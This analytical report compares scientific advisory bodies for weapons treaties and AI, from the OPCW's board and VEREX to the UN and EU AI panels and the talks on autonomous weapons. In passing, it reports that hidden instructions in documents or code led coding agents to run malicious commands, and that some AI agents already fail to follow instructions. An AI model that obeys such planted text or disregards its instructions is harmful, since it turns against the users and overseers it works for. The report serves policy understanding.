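| VEREX, 1992–1993 | Which measures might verify the biological treaty? | Nobody; states fixed the question in 1991 | Each state sent its own experts | No | Nobody, unless a majority of states asked for a conference |
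| Proposed biological mechanism | What does new science mean for the treaty? | States; the experts may propose topics | States | Yes | Nobody |
| Nuclear ban treaty's advisory group | What do members need to know about the treaty and nuclear risks? | Member states or the group | Member states | Yes | Nobody |
| UN panel on nuclear war | What would a nuclear war do? | Nobody; the General Assembly fixed the question in 2024 | The UN Secretary-General | Only further research | Nobody |

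### The chemical weapons board

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a board to help the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) "render specialized advice" to member states (treaty quoted in OPCW, *The Scientific Advisory Board*). The scientists advise the Director-General, who then advises governments.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) settled few details of the Scientific Advisory Board's mandate. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, the treaty gave the board only one definite occasion for its work, the conferences at which members review the treaty. Governments did not adopt the board's detailed terms of reference until December 1997, after the treaty had entered into force in April.

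The 25 members of the OPCW's scientific advisory board serve in a personal capacity for up to two three-year terms. Member states stay out of the dialogue between the board and the Director-General to protect the scientists' independence, according to the report of a board meeting (OPCW, 2021). States only take note of the Director-General's response. This limits governments' ability to pressure the scientists but also makes it easier for them to ignore the board's advice.

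### From advice to decision: aerosols that act on the brain

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals as weapons but allows some uses in law enforcement, which is why police may still use tear gas. It did not make clear whether police could also use chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped chemicals related to the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding more than 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the chemicals.

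The board could advise on dose. The dose of such a chemical that makes a person unconscious is not far below the dose that stops their breathing, and people near a vent inhale much more than people across the room. Before the treaty's 2013 review conference, the board advised that the known chemicals had a low margin of safety as aerosols and that "non-lethal" was the wrong word for them.

Only member states could settle whether the treaty allowed the use of these chemicals, because the question was legal and political. Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort to get a decision. On 1 December 2021, the members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and China voted against.

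The decision came nineteen years after the Moscow theatre siege and at least eight years after the board's advice. The pharmacology had changed little, so the delay was mostly political. The board's advice made it hard to argue that police could use such an aerosol safely if they were careful, and governments could still draw on that advice once enough of them wanted to act. But the deaths in the siege had already shown the danger, and governments might have reached the same decision without the board.

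Members moved faster after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The Director-General asked the board about such agents and the board replied that July, but the poisoning gave members a much stronger reason to act than the reply did. In November 2019 they agreed by consensus to add these agents to the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, the first change ever made to the treaty's lists.

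The board has since begun to consider AI. In 2022 researchers at an American drug discovery company reported that they had changed a model designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it sought them instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make them, which is much harder. In 2025 a temporary working group of the board began to study how AI could affect the treaty, including how it might help inspectors.

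### VEREX: a study of verification without a verdict

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The 1991 Gulf War drew attention to this gap because Iraq had a biological weapons programme, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022). That September, the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint".

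Governments chose their own delegates, not all of whom were scientists. According to the FAS (1993), an official responsible for verification at the US arms control agency led the American delegation. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, chaired the group. It met four times, for two weeks each, between March 1992 and September 1993.

The delegates had to look for measures that could reveal whether a country was making biological agents "of types and in quantities" that had no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. This is harder than looking for a nuclear explosion, because a factory can use much of the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. VEREX's *Report* (1993) sets out the 21 measures on the group's initial list, which the delegates later revised:

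| Place | Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Monitoring of information | Scientific publications, laws, data on transfers and production |
| Off-site | Exchange of data | Declarations, notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites, aircraft, ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site | Inspections | Sampling, observation, audits |
| On-site | Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
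| On-site | Inspections | Interviews, checks of key equipment, sampling, medical examinations |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | Instruments or resident staff |

They judged each measure by what information it would provide, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, and whether it could resolve doubts about compliance. They also considered the equipment and staff it would require, its legal and financial implications, and its effects on research, industry and trade secrets.

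The VEREX experts agreed that no single measure would be enough. A satellite image may show a large laboratory but not what is growing inside, and a government can leave things out of a declaration. Inspectors with both the image and the declaration can at least compare the building and its equipment with what the government declared. VEREX examined five combinations of measures as examples but stressed that it was not proposing a verification system, which was outside its mandate.

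The group also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments reported that the access they gave had not exposed commercial secrets. These results were encouraging, but both inspections were friendly and could not show what would happen when inspectors came from a rival country.

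VEREX concluded by consensus that some measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the treaty. This is much weaker than the checkable claims that seismologists made about nuclear tests, because it includes no threshold and no estimate of how often inspectors would catch a violator. The conclusion was vague partly because many of the measures depended on agreed lists of agents and quantities, which the experts found difficult to draw up, and partly because the mandate required a consensus report describing the group's work. Governments could quote the report for or against inspections, since many reservations preceded its conclusion.

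### The failure of the protocol

Member states had to discuss the report only if a majority of them asked for a conference. A majority did, and the conference met in September 1994. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* describes the conference as the first opportunity to combine the experts' technical assessment with political considerations.

The conference set up a new group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty, called a protocol. The group's mandate called for measures that were "reliable, cost effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). More reliable inspections are usually more intrusive. VEREX had described the strengths and drawbacks of each measure, but nobody had asked it how much intrusion was worth accepting for a given gain in reliability.

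The negotiators met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Their last draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. Tóth, who also chaired these talks, offered a compromise text in 2001. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and the negotiations collapsed.

The American government said that the protocol would not be effective. Revill and colleagues add that the government also wanted to protect secrets about its defences against biological weapons, and that American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial information. Some other major powers partly shared these concerns, and most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" in the talks.

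Better scientific advice would probably not have saved the protocol. Experts could have refined the lists of agents and quantities, but that would not have settled whether the United States would open its biodefence laboratories to inspectors. The chemical treaty has inspections even though its scientific board did not exist when governments negotiated it. Revill and colleagues cite Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thinks chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of guilt about their industry's past, a history that biotechnology companies did not have.

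### The proposed biological advisory mechanism

For the next two decades, members of the Biological Weapons Convention relied mainly on national papers, occasional panels and brief discussions of new science at their five-yearly review conferences. Many considered this inadequate. Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee in 2016, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. The 2022 review conference asked a working group to recommend a permanent mechanism.

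Some governments wanted the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) to have a small expert committee, and others wanted a body open to every member. CBW Events (2024) reports that by 2024 most delegates who stated a preference accepted a mixture of the two. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes how this would work. Each state could name one expert to a large Review Group, which would survey topics that states choose. A Reporting Committee of 25 people serving in a personal capacity would then study the same topics and make recommendations. Both bodies would work by consensus but record minority views.

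The open group gives small countries a seat, and the committee is small enough to do detailed work. But the committee would start from a survey by experts whom governments had picked one by one. Under this draft, regular meetings would take only ten days a year, four for the open group and six for the committee. The mechanism would also get three full-time staff, a large increase for a treaty whose support unit had only three people in 2022.

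Delegates revised the draft several times and argued at length over who should receive the experts' reports. The UN's *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a machine-made transcript from 18 August 2026, shows Russia and Cuba resisting annual reports to the yearly meeting of member states. Britain replied that the body's advice on emerging science would lose much of its value if five annual reports were held back for a review conference. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates reached a compromise the next day, under which the Review Group would report to states every year and the review conference would receive a five-year compilation.

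By the end of August, delegates had at least informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the working group's full report, but they had not settled the role of consensus in the new bodies or the powers of the yearly meeting. All agreement is provisional until they adopt the full text. Russia withheld approval of several uncontroversial passages about the science mechanism until others approved a paragraph elsewhere in the report. Many governments also see the mechanism as half of a bargain. The other half, a programme of technical cooperation, has become caught up in an old dispute over export controls and sanctions.

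As of early December 2026, the mechanism still does not exist. The working group holds its last session from 7 to 11 December, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". If that happens, governments will not get an advisory body that nearly all of them say they want, largely because of disagreements unrelated to science.

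### Nuclear advice without the nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021. By September 2025, 73 states had ratified it, none of them nuclear-armed. Its members agreed in 2022 to create a Scientific Advisory Group, which started work in February 2023 with 15 experts. *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, by the group's co-chairs, Lewis and Mian (2025), reproduces its broad mandate. The group may offer advice on its own initiative, and may cover disarmament, the risks of nuclear weapons and their effects on people.

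The Scientific Advisory Group of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has no special access to the countries that own the weapons. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025) relies on outside estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states have about 12,300 warheads. In 2024, Russia and the United States published no totals for their deployed long-range weapons, for the first time since their last arms treaty took effect in 2011. The group suggested limits on nuclear exercises during crises, but the TPNW's members do not hold such exercises and cannot force other states to limit theirs.

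Treaty members can do more on their own territory. Britain and the United States carried out 33 nuclear test explosions in what is now Kiribati, a member of the treaty, and nobody has comprehensively studied the long-term effects on health there. The group recommended that members help with medical assessments and environmental sampling, which they can do without British or American permission.

The group's best-known success began in October 2023, when it recommended a new international study of the effects of nuclear war because the last UN study dated from 1989. Members of the ban treaty took the proposal to the UN General Assembly, whose disarmament committee approved it in November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only France, Russia and Britain voted against it.

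The UN Secretary-General appointed the resulting panel's 21 members in July 2025, and the panel is to report in 2027. Its mandate covers the effects of a nuclear war from the first days to decades afterward, including effects on climate, health, farming and the world economy. The panel may draw conclusions and identify gaps in research, but the General Assembly did not ask it to advise governments on what to do about their weapons.

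Three nuclear powers opposed the panel but could not block it, because the General Assembly decides by majority vote. Any one of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule of the Biological Weapons Convention. But a majority cannot make the opponents cooperate, and the resolution only encourages states to provide data and money. Scientists can model smoke, crop failure and famine without secret documents, but they have to assume how many weapons a war would involve and where they would fall. A government that dislikes the results can dispute those assumptions without revealing its own war plans.

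The advisory group probably deserves some credit for the panel, which was created less than two years after the group recommended it. However, the main account of this success comes from the group's co-chairs, and the idea of a new UN study was already about a decade old. The group gave the idea an official route to the General Assembly. The proposal was also fairly easy to support, because voting for a study does not commit a government to giving up anything.

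### Do permanent boards have more influence?

A permanent board can retain its expertise and repeat its advice until governments are ready to use it. The decision on aerosols supports this. VEREX, by contrast, ended in 1993 without resolving the question of agents and quantities, and did not meet again.

VEREX was short-lived, but it had influence quickly. Within about a year of its report, governments agreed to negotiate a legally binding protocol. They had requested the study because many of them already wanted to strengthen the treaty, so it reached them when they had a decision to make. The chemical weapons board has lasted far longer, but in the two cases here, member states acted on its advice only when they had political reasons.

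Permanent boards and temporary groups also overlap in practice. The chemical weapons board sets up temporary groups when it needs specialists, as it has for AI. The Group of Scientific Experts on nuclear testing started with a request for a single report, but governments kept it going for twenty years.

Having someone who must respond to scientific advice may matter more than having a permanent board to give it. The OPCW's inspectors, laboratories and Director-General need technical advice to do their jobs, and they can use some of the board's advice without waiting for a vote of member states. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation, so its proposed mechanism would send advice mainly to governments, none of which would have to reply.

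Under the 2025 draft, the new mechanism would end unless the next review conference renewed it. These conferences work by consensus, so a single government that disliked the experts' findings could block renewal.

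## Mandates of the expert panels on advanced AI

Of the three main expert panels on advanced AI, only the European Union's advises an organisation with power over companies. That organisation, the European Commission, can demand documents from AI developers and order them to restrict a model. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI advise governments in general, and no government has to reply to either.

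### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, which went through several rounds of review (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to the advisory panel of nominees from governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to civil society groups and companies. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The government nominees gave only technical feedback. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United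 States.

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, so no government or committee can hold up publication by withholding consent. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on how the project works, contributors should try to reach consensus but can have dissenting views noted.

The report covers general-purpose AI. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second dropped these to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise with the most capable systems, such as loss of control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The second edition still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the narrower scope would help the report complement the UN panel's work.

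The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, although it describes at length how companies and governments could manage the risks. It sets out an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may lock in ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. How long to wait depends partly on how much risk a government will tolerate, so the report leaves that choice to governments, much as Eisenhower's advisers left him to decide how much undetected testing he could accept.

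The yearly schedule soon proved too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they were adding shorter "Key Updates". The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

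No treaty or UN resolution requires another edition. The report depends on governments that want it, above all Britain, whose AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The report also grew out of a summit series that has hosts lined up through 2028 but still relies on informal rules and an ad hoc secretariat, according to the briefing *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, including Bengio, 2026). The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A third edition early that year would keep to the existing pattern and give delegates a recent report to read.

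### The UN panel

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. An earlier UN advisory body recommended it after spending nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

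The UN Secretary-General ran an open call and proposed 40 candidates, whom the General Assembly then appointed. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Governments could nominate candidates but, unlike the states that sent delegates to VEREX, could not send their own experts. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as their first co-chairs.

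The resolution asks the panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by analysing existing research. It does not provide for the panel to run its own tests of AI models. The panel must produce one summary report a year, which must not prescribe policy. It may also publish thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. This may be the most useful clause in the mandate, because it lets the panel take up a new problem without asking permission, whereas governments fixed VEREX's question in advance. The panel did this in September 2026, when it published a brief on the Hugging Face breach.

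The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is the panel's main audience. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend this yearly meeting, which lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report and the meeting's co-chairs write a summary, but governments do not have to say what they will do about the findings. The second Dialogue, in May 2027, should produce a slightly firmer outcome, because its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The panel's own co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly met for a briefing on the panel on 19 June 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

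The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may not deal with military AI. This limit appears only in the resolution's preamble, but the panel treats it as binding. Its first report leaves out military applications and autonomous weapons, as well as the misuse of chemistry and biology where that is a military matter. The line can be hard to draw, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal, a hospital's security team or an army. The panel can describe such a model and its criminal uses, but not its military uses.

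The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate sooner. It could do so when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, during the session that begins in September 2027. By then the panel will have published only one full annual report.

### What the UN panel found in July 2026

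The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The members broadly agreed on the findings, but none had to endorse every point. The report shows signs of haste, such as a statistic about new kinds of jobs that starts from 1945 in the summary but 1940 in the main text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the report in its launch announcement as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

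The panel's main finding is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel also cites research showing that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four to seven months.

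If that trend continued, the limit would grow by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the preliminary report and the next annual one. An agent that could manage a two-hour task in July 2026 could manage a task of roughly five to eleven hours by May 2027. The trend may not hold, but at that rate a yearly report could quickly go out of date.

The report says less about what governments can rely on to keep these systems safe. The companies that build the most capable models also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results those companies choose to share. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already do not. Attackers can also turn agents against their users. In one set of tests, they hid instructions in documents or code and got widely used coding agents to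 run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

Control over advanced AI is concentrated in a few places. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess the most advanced models themselves. This is a good reason to have a panel that reports to all governments.

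More than half of the report concerns subjects that the second *International AI Safety Report* dropped or never covered, such as health, farming, schools and languages. The panel finds that AI designed for a specific task often brings measurable benefits, provided the institutions around it work. In India, for instance, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, within a care network that could treat those who needed it. Translation into less widely used languages can still be dangerous. One system translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

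Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127 per cent better. In a later test, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, but the tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

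The findings on jobs are weaker. Employment fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that a country's institutions shape the outcome. That may well be true, but the American figure covers only young workers, so the two results are not directly comparable. The panel is more cautious elsewhere, saying that researchers cannot yet show whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across an economy, or how far AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic.

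The panel did not always keep to its non-prescriptive mandate. It calls for "legal incentives" to make companies develop safer systems, and says the "most urgent governance shift required" to deal with AI persuasion is to regulate how systems are built as well as what they produce. It also describes a UN platform as a promising place for continuous talks between AI companies, governments and scientists. These are policy views, even though the panel does not label them recommendations. The ban on prescription seems mainly to keep the panel's advice general.

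### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives its scientific panel the narrower and more practical job of helping the Commission enforce the law on general-purpose AI models. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on how to test them and which ones pose systemic risks. National regulators can also ask for its help.

The Commission selects the members for their technical expertise. They must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. In March 2025 the Commission adopted rules that allow up to 60 members with renewable two-year terms, and it invited applications that summer. Member states do not nominate individual experts, but the Commission must ensure a fair geographical and gender balance.

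Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The second ground is useful because a company might build a dangerous model with less computation than the law's threshold for presuming systemic risk. An alert could lead the Commission to apply the stricter rules to that model.

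After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the company and test the model, if necessary with access to its source code. It may then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The panel can also ask for information it needs for its work. It has to explain why, and the Commission decides whether to send the company a legally binding request. The Commission also does not have to act on the panel's alerts.

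Both powers have applied only since 2 August 2026. The Act does not require the Commission to publish alerts or requests for information, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the panel has used either power. Secrecy may be reasonable while the Commission is investigating a company, but it will also make the panel's influence hard to judge.

### The mandates compared

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
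|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can general-purpose AI do, what are its risks, and how can people manage them? | What does research show about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | Which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and how can regulators test them? |
| Client | Governments in the summit series | All UN member states, through the Global Dialogue | The European Commission's AI Office and national regulators |
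| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable systems | All non-military AI | Mainly general-purpose models on the EU market; not military or national security uses |
| Output | Full reports and Key Updates | Annual reports and thematic briefs | Advice and qualified alerts |
| Timing | About once a year, with updates when the writers see a need | Once a year, with briefs at any time | At any time |
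| Powers over companies | None | None | None directly; it can prompt the Commission to use its own |
| May it recommend? | No | No | Yes, on technical matters such as how to classify a model |

### What each panel could do about a model that helps attackers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its new AI model, Mythos, could give substantial help to someone attacking computer systems. The model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It could also turn publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

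The UN panel included the case in its preliminary report on 1 July, twelve weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The panel relied heavily on accounts by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. The panel happened to be writing a report due that summer already, so its thematic brief on the Hugging Face breach is a better guide to how fast it can work. That brief came out roughly two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which Common Dreams dates to July.

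A brief could explain how much the model helps, who might misuse it and which safeguards have worked in other industries. It could not tell a government to keep the model off the market, and it would have to leave out what a hostile army might do with the model. Governments could read the brief at once, but a finding published in September 2026 would not reach the Global Dialogue until May 2027.

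The *International AI Safety Report* would probably give the fullest account of the evidence, but perhaps not soon. Its second edition came out two months before the Mythos announcement, so a third edition in early 2027 would come about ten months after the announcement. A Key Update could come sooner, depending on when the team decides that one is needed. In 2025 the first update came almost nine months after the full report, and the second only six weeks later. The second edition also covered a similar finding. Several companies had added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report could present this to governments as a pattern across the industry, which no single company's announcement could establish.

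The EU panel could in principle send an alert within days, since it needs only a reasoned suspicion rather than a finished review of the research. The Commission would inform the member states and might then ask the company for its test results, examine the model and order changes. The Act sets no overall deadline for this process. A serious evaluation would probably take at least weeks, and longer if the company went to court.

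In April 2026, however, the panel could not have sent an alert about Mythos, because Article 90 did not yet apply. Even now, the model's restricted release might make an alert difficult, because the Act covers models placed on the EU market and lawyers could dispute whether access for a few chosen partners counts. The panel could therefore do most about a dangerous model once it is on sale, when attackers may already be using it.

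### Does the UN panel duplicate the Safety Report?

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other computer scientists, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the panel and are senior advisers to the report. Both projects summarise existing research and avoid formal recommendations. The UN panel's first report cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma", and gives much the same account of why safety tests are becoming less reliable.

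When two panels' mandates overlap, the few scientists who understand the most advanced models well enough to write about them lose research time to a second summary. A minister who receives two reports may also read neither, or quote whichever is more convenient. Agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely on many of the same studies and some of the same people.

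The UN panel says in its FAQ that it fills a gap that no existing body addresses. It contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", but that is not a fair description of the *International AI Safety Report*, which has had two editions, an interim version and two updates. The stronger argument for the UN panel is that more governments take part. The General Assembly appointed its members, and every UN member state has a seat at the meeting that receives its reports. The advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* began with the countries invited to Bletchley Park, and most of the world's governments still have no nominee on it. A government that had no part in choosing the experts may have less reason to trust them, just as Soviet delegates had little reason to trust American seismographs.

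The subjects of the two reports also differ more than the shared names suggest. Of the seven areas in the UN panel's report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals closely with perhaps three: technical progress, security, and governance. It also has a chapter on jobs but omits most of what the UN panel covers on education, farming, languages and children's rights. It goes deeper where the two overlap. Its main text is about three times as long, and it has more than 30 writers, whereas the UN panel lists three people who help its members with editing and drafting.

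This suggests a workable division of labour, in which the UN panel relies largely on the *International AI Safety Report* for its account of the most advanced systems and puts its own effort into everything else. The panel's choice of subjects only partly fits this division. Its first brief was about loss of control, which is central to the other report. The panel had good reason to choose that subject, because governments were about to meet in New York and the incident was new. Its planned briefs on child safety and the environment would add more, because the *International AI Safety Report* has largely stopped covering those subjects.

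The case for keeping both projects also depends on whether both will last. The *International AI Safety Report* could end if Britain stopped supporting it, and the General Assembly could change or end the UN panel's mandate at its review. While neither is secure, some duplication is an inexpensive safeguard against losing one of them. If governments later made both permanent, they would have a stronger reason to merge the work on frontier risks or formally assign it to one project.

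## Expert groups on autonomous weapons and other military AI

The UN's AI panel does not cover military AI, so governments have to get technical advice on it elsewhere. The main official source is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines and booby-traps. Each government chooses its own delegates to the group, and they speak on its behalf.

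Other experts speak for themselves or for an organisation with its own views. They include experts from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain.

### The group's mandate and the consensus rule

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up the governmental group. Its most recent completed mandate, from 2023, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who revised a "rolling text" of possible rules as delegations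 commented.

Unlike the seismologists of 1976, the weapons group drafted rules, and nobody asked it to measure anything.

Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 members can block a decision. A majority at the 2021 review conference wanted to negotiate new law but could not. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing the negotiations. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, finds that several great powers have consistently opposed new rules and that weaker states have responded by forming coalitions. Together, these practices have hindered the compromise that a consensus rule is supposed to encourage.

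### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Most definitions turn on what a weapon can do after someone switches it on. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces how the wording changed:

| Date | Text | What the system does without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ICRC | Acquires, tracks, selects and attacks targets |
| 2015 | ICRC | Selects and attacks; selecting includes searching, identifying and tracking |
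| 2019 | The group's agreed conclusions | Identifies, selects *or* engages |
| August 2024 | Rolling text | Identifies, selects and engages, or supports these tasks |
| November 2024 | Rolling text | Identifies and/or selects, and engages |
| May 2025 | Rolling text | Selects and engages |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | Rolling text | Identifies, selects and engages |

When a definition of autonomous weapons joins its verbs with "and", a weapon must do everything listed on its own to qualify, so adding a verb can narrow the definition. In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify" because he thought selecting a target already included identifying it. Some governments objected that these were separate stages of targeting, and worried that the shorter wording would blur the line between autonomous weapons and others. "Identify" was restored in December.

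Sari, a professor of international law, thinks the delegates should have focused on who picks the individual target. Even with a highly autonomous weapon, people choose the category of target and build the profile that the machine looks for.

### The Harpy under rival definitions

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. As Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an operator can launch it without knowing where any target is. The Harpy searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts the attack.

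Suppose that an operator sends a Harpy into a set area to attack any radar of the types in its library:

| Definition | Does it cover the Harpy? |
|---|---|
| British statement, 2018: a system that detects targets by its controller's parameters is not selecting them by its own reasoning | Probably not |
| Selects and engages (May 2025) | Yes, because it chooses which radar to attack |
| Identifies, selects and engages (August 2024) | Unclear, because people decided beforehand what a hostile radar looks like |
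| The same three verbs, but people may set the target's parameters (December 2025) | Yes |
| As in December, but not if personnel determine "the specific target or group of targets" (June 2026) | Disputed, because "every hostile radar in this area" might be a group |
| The text of September 2026, as the chair read it | Yes |

The British statement was about Phalanx, a ship's gun system that shoots down incoming missiles. In the first row, the same reasoning is applied to the Harpy.

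The exclusion added in 2026 was meant for weapons such as homing missiles, which an operator fires at a target already chosen, but several governments saw a loophole in it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, Ireland's delegate argues that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. For example, an air-defence battery may drive away and something else may take its place. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh and others preferred the wording "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group.

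The chair kept his own phrase, "specific group of targets", and put his interpretation of it on record shortly before the group adopted its report. According to a United Nations transcript, he said it meant a grouping that the attackers themselves had determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the weapon selects would not qualify. His interpretation closes most of the loophole, although a government that disagrees with it can point out that it is not in the text.

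His reading also creates a difficulty. He said the definition depended on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. But if an operator sends the same Harpy against one battery that scouts have already found, the exclusion seems to apply, even though the weapon can still choose its target.

South Korea suggested adding a reference to lethal force or causing death to the draft definition, which might have excluded weapons aimed at equipment. Panama replied that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects civilian objects too. Under a compromise already in the draft, a weapon still meets the definition even if a particular use of it kills nobody.

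### What the governments cut in September 2026

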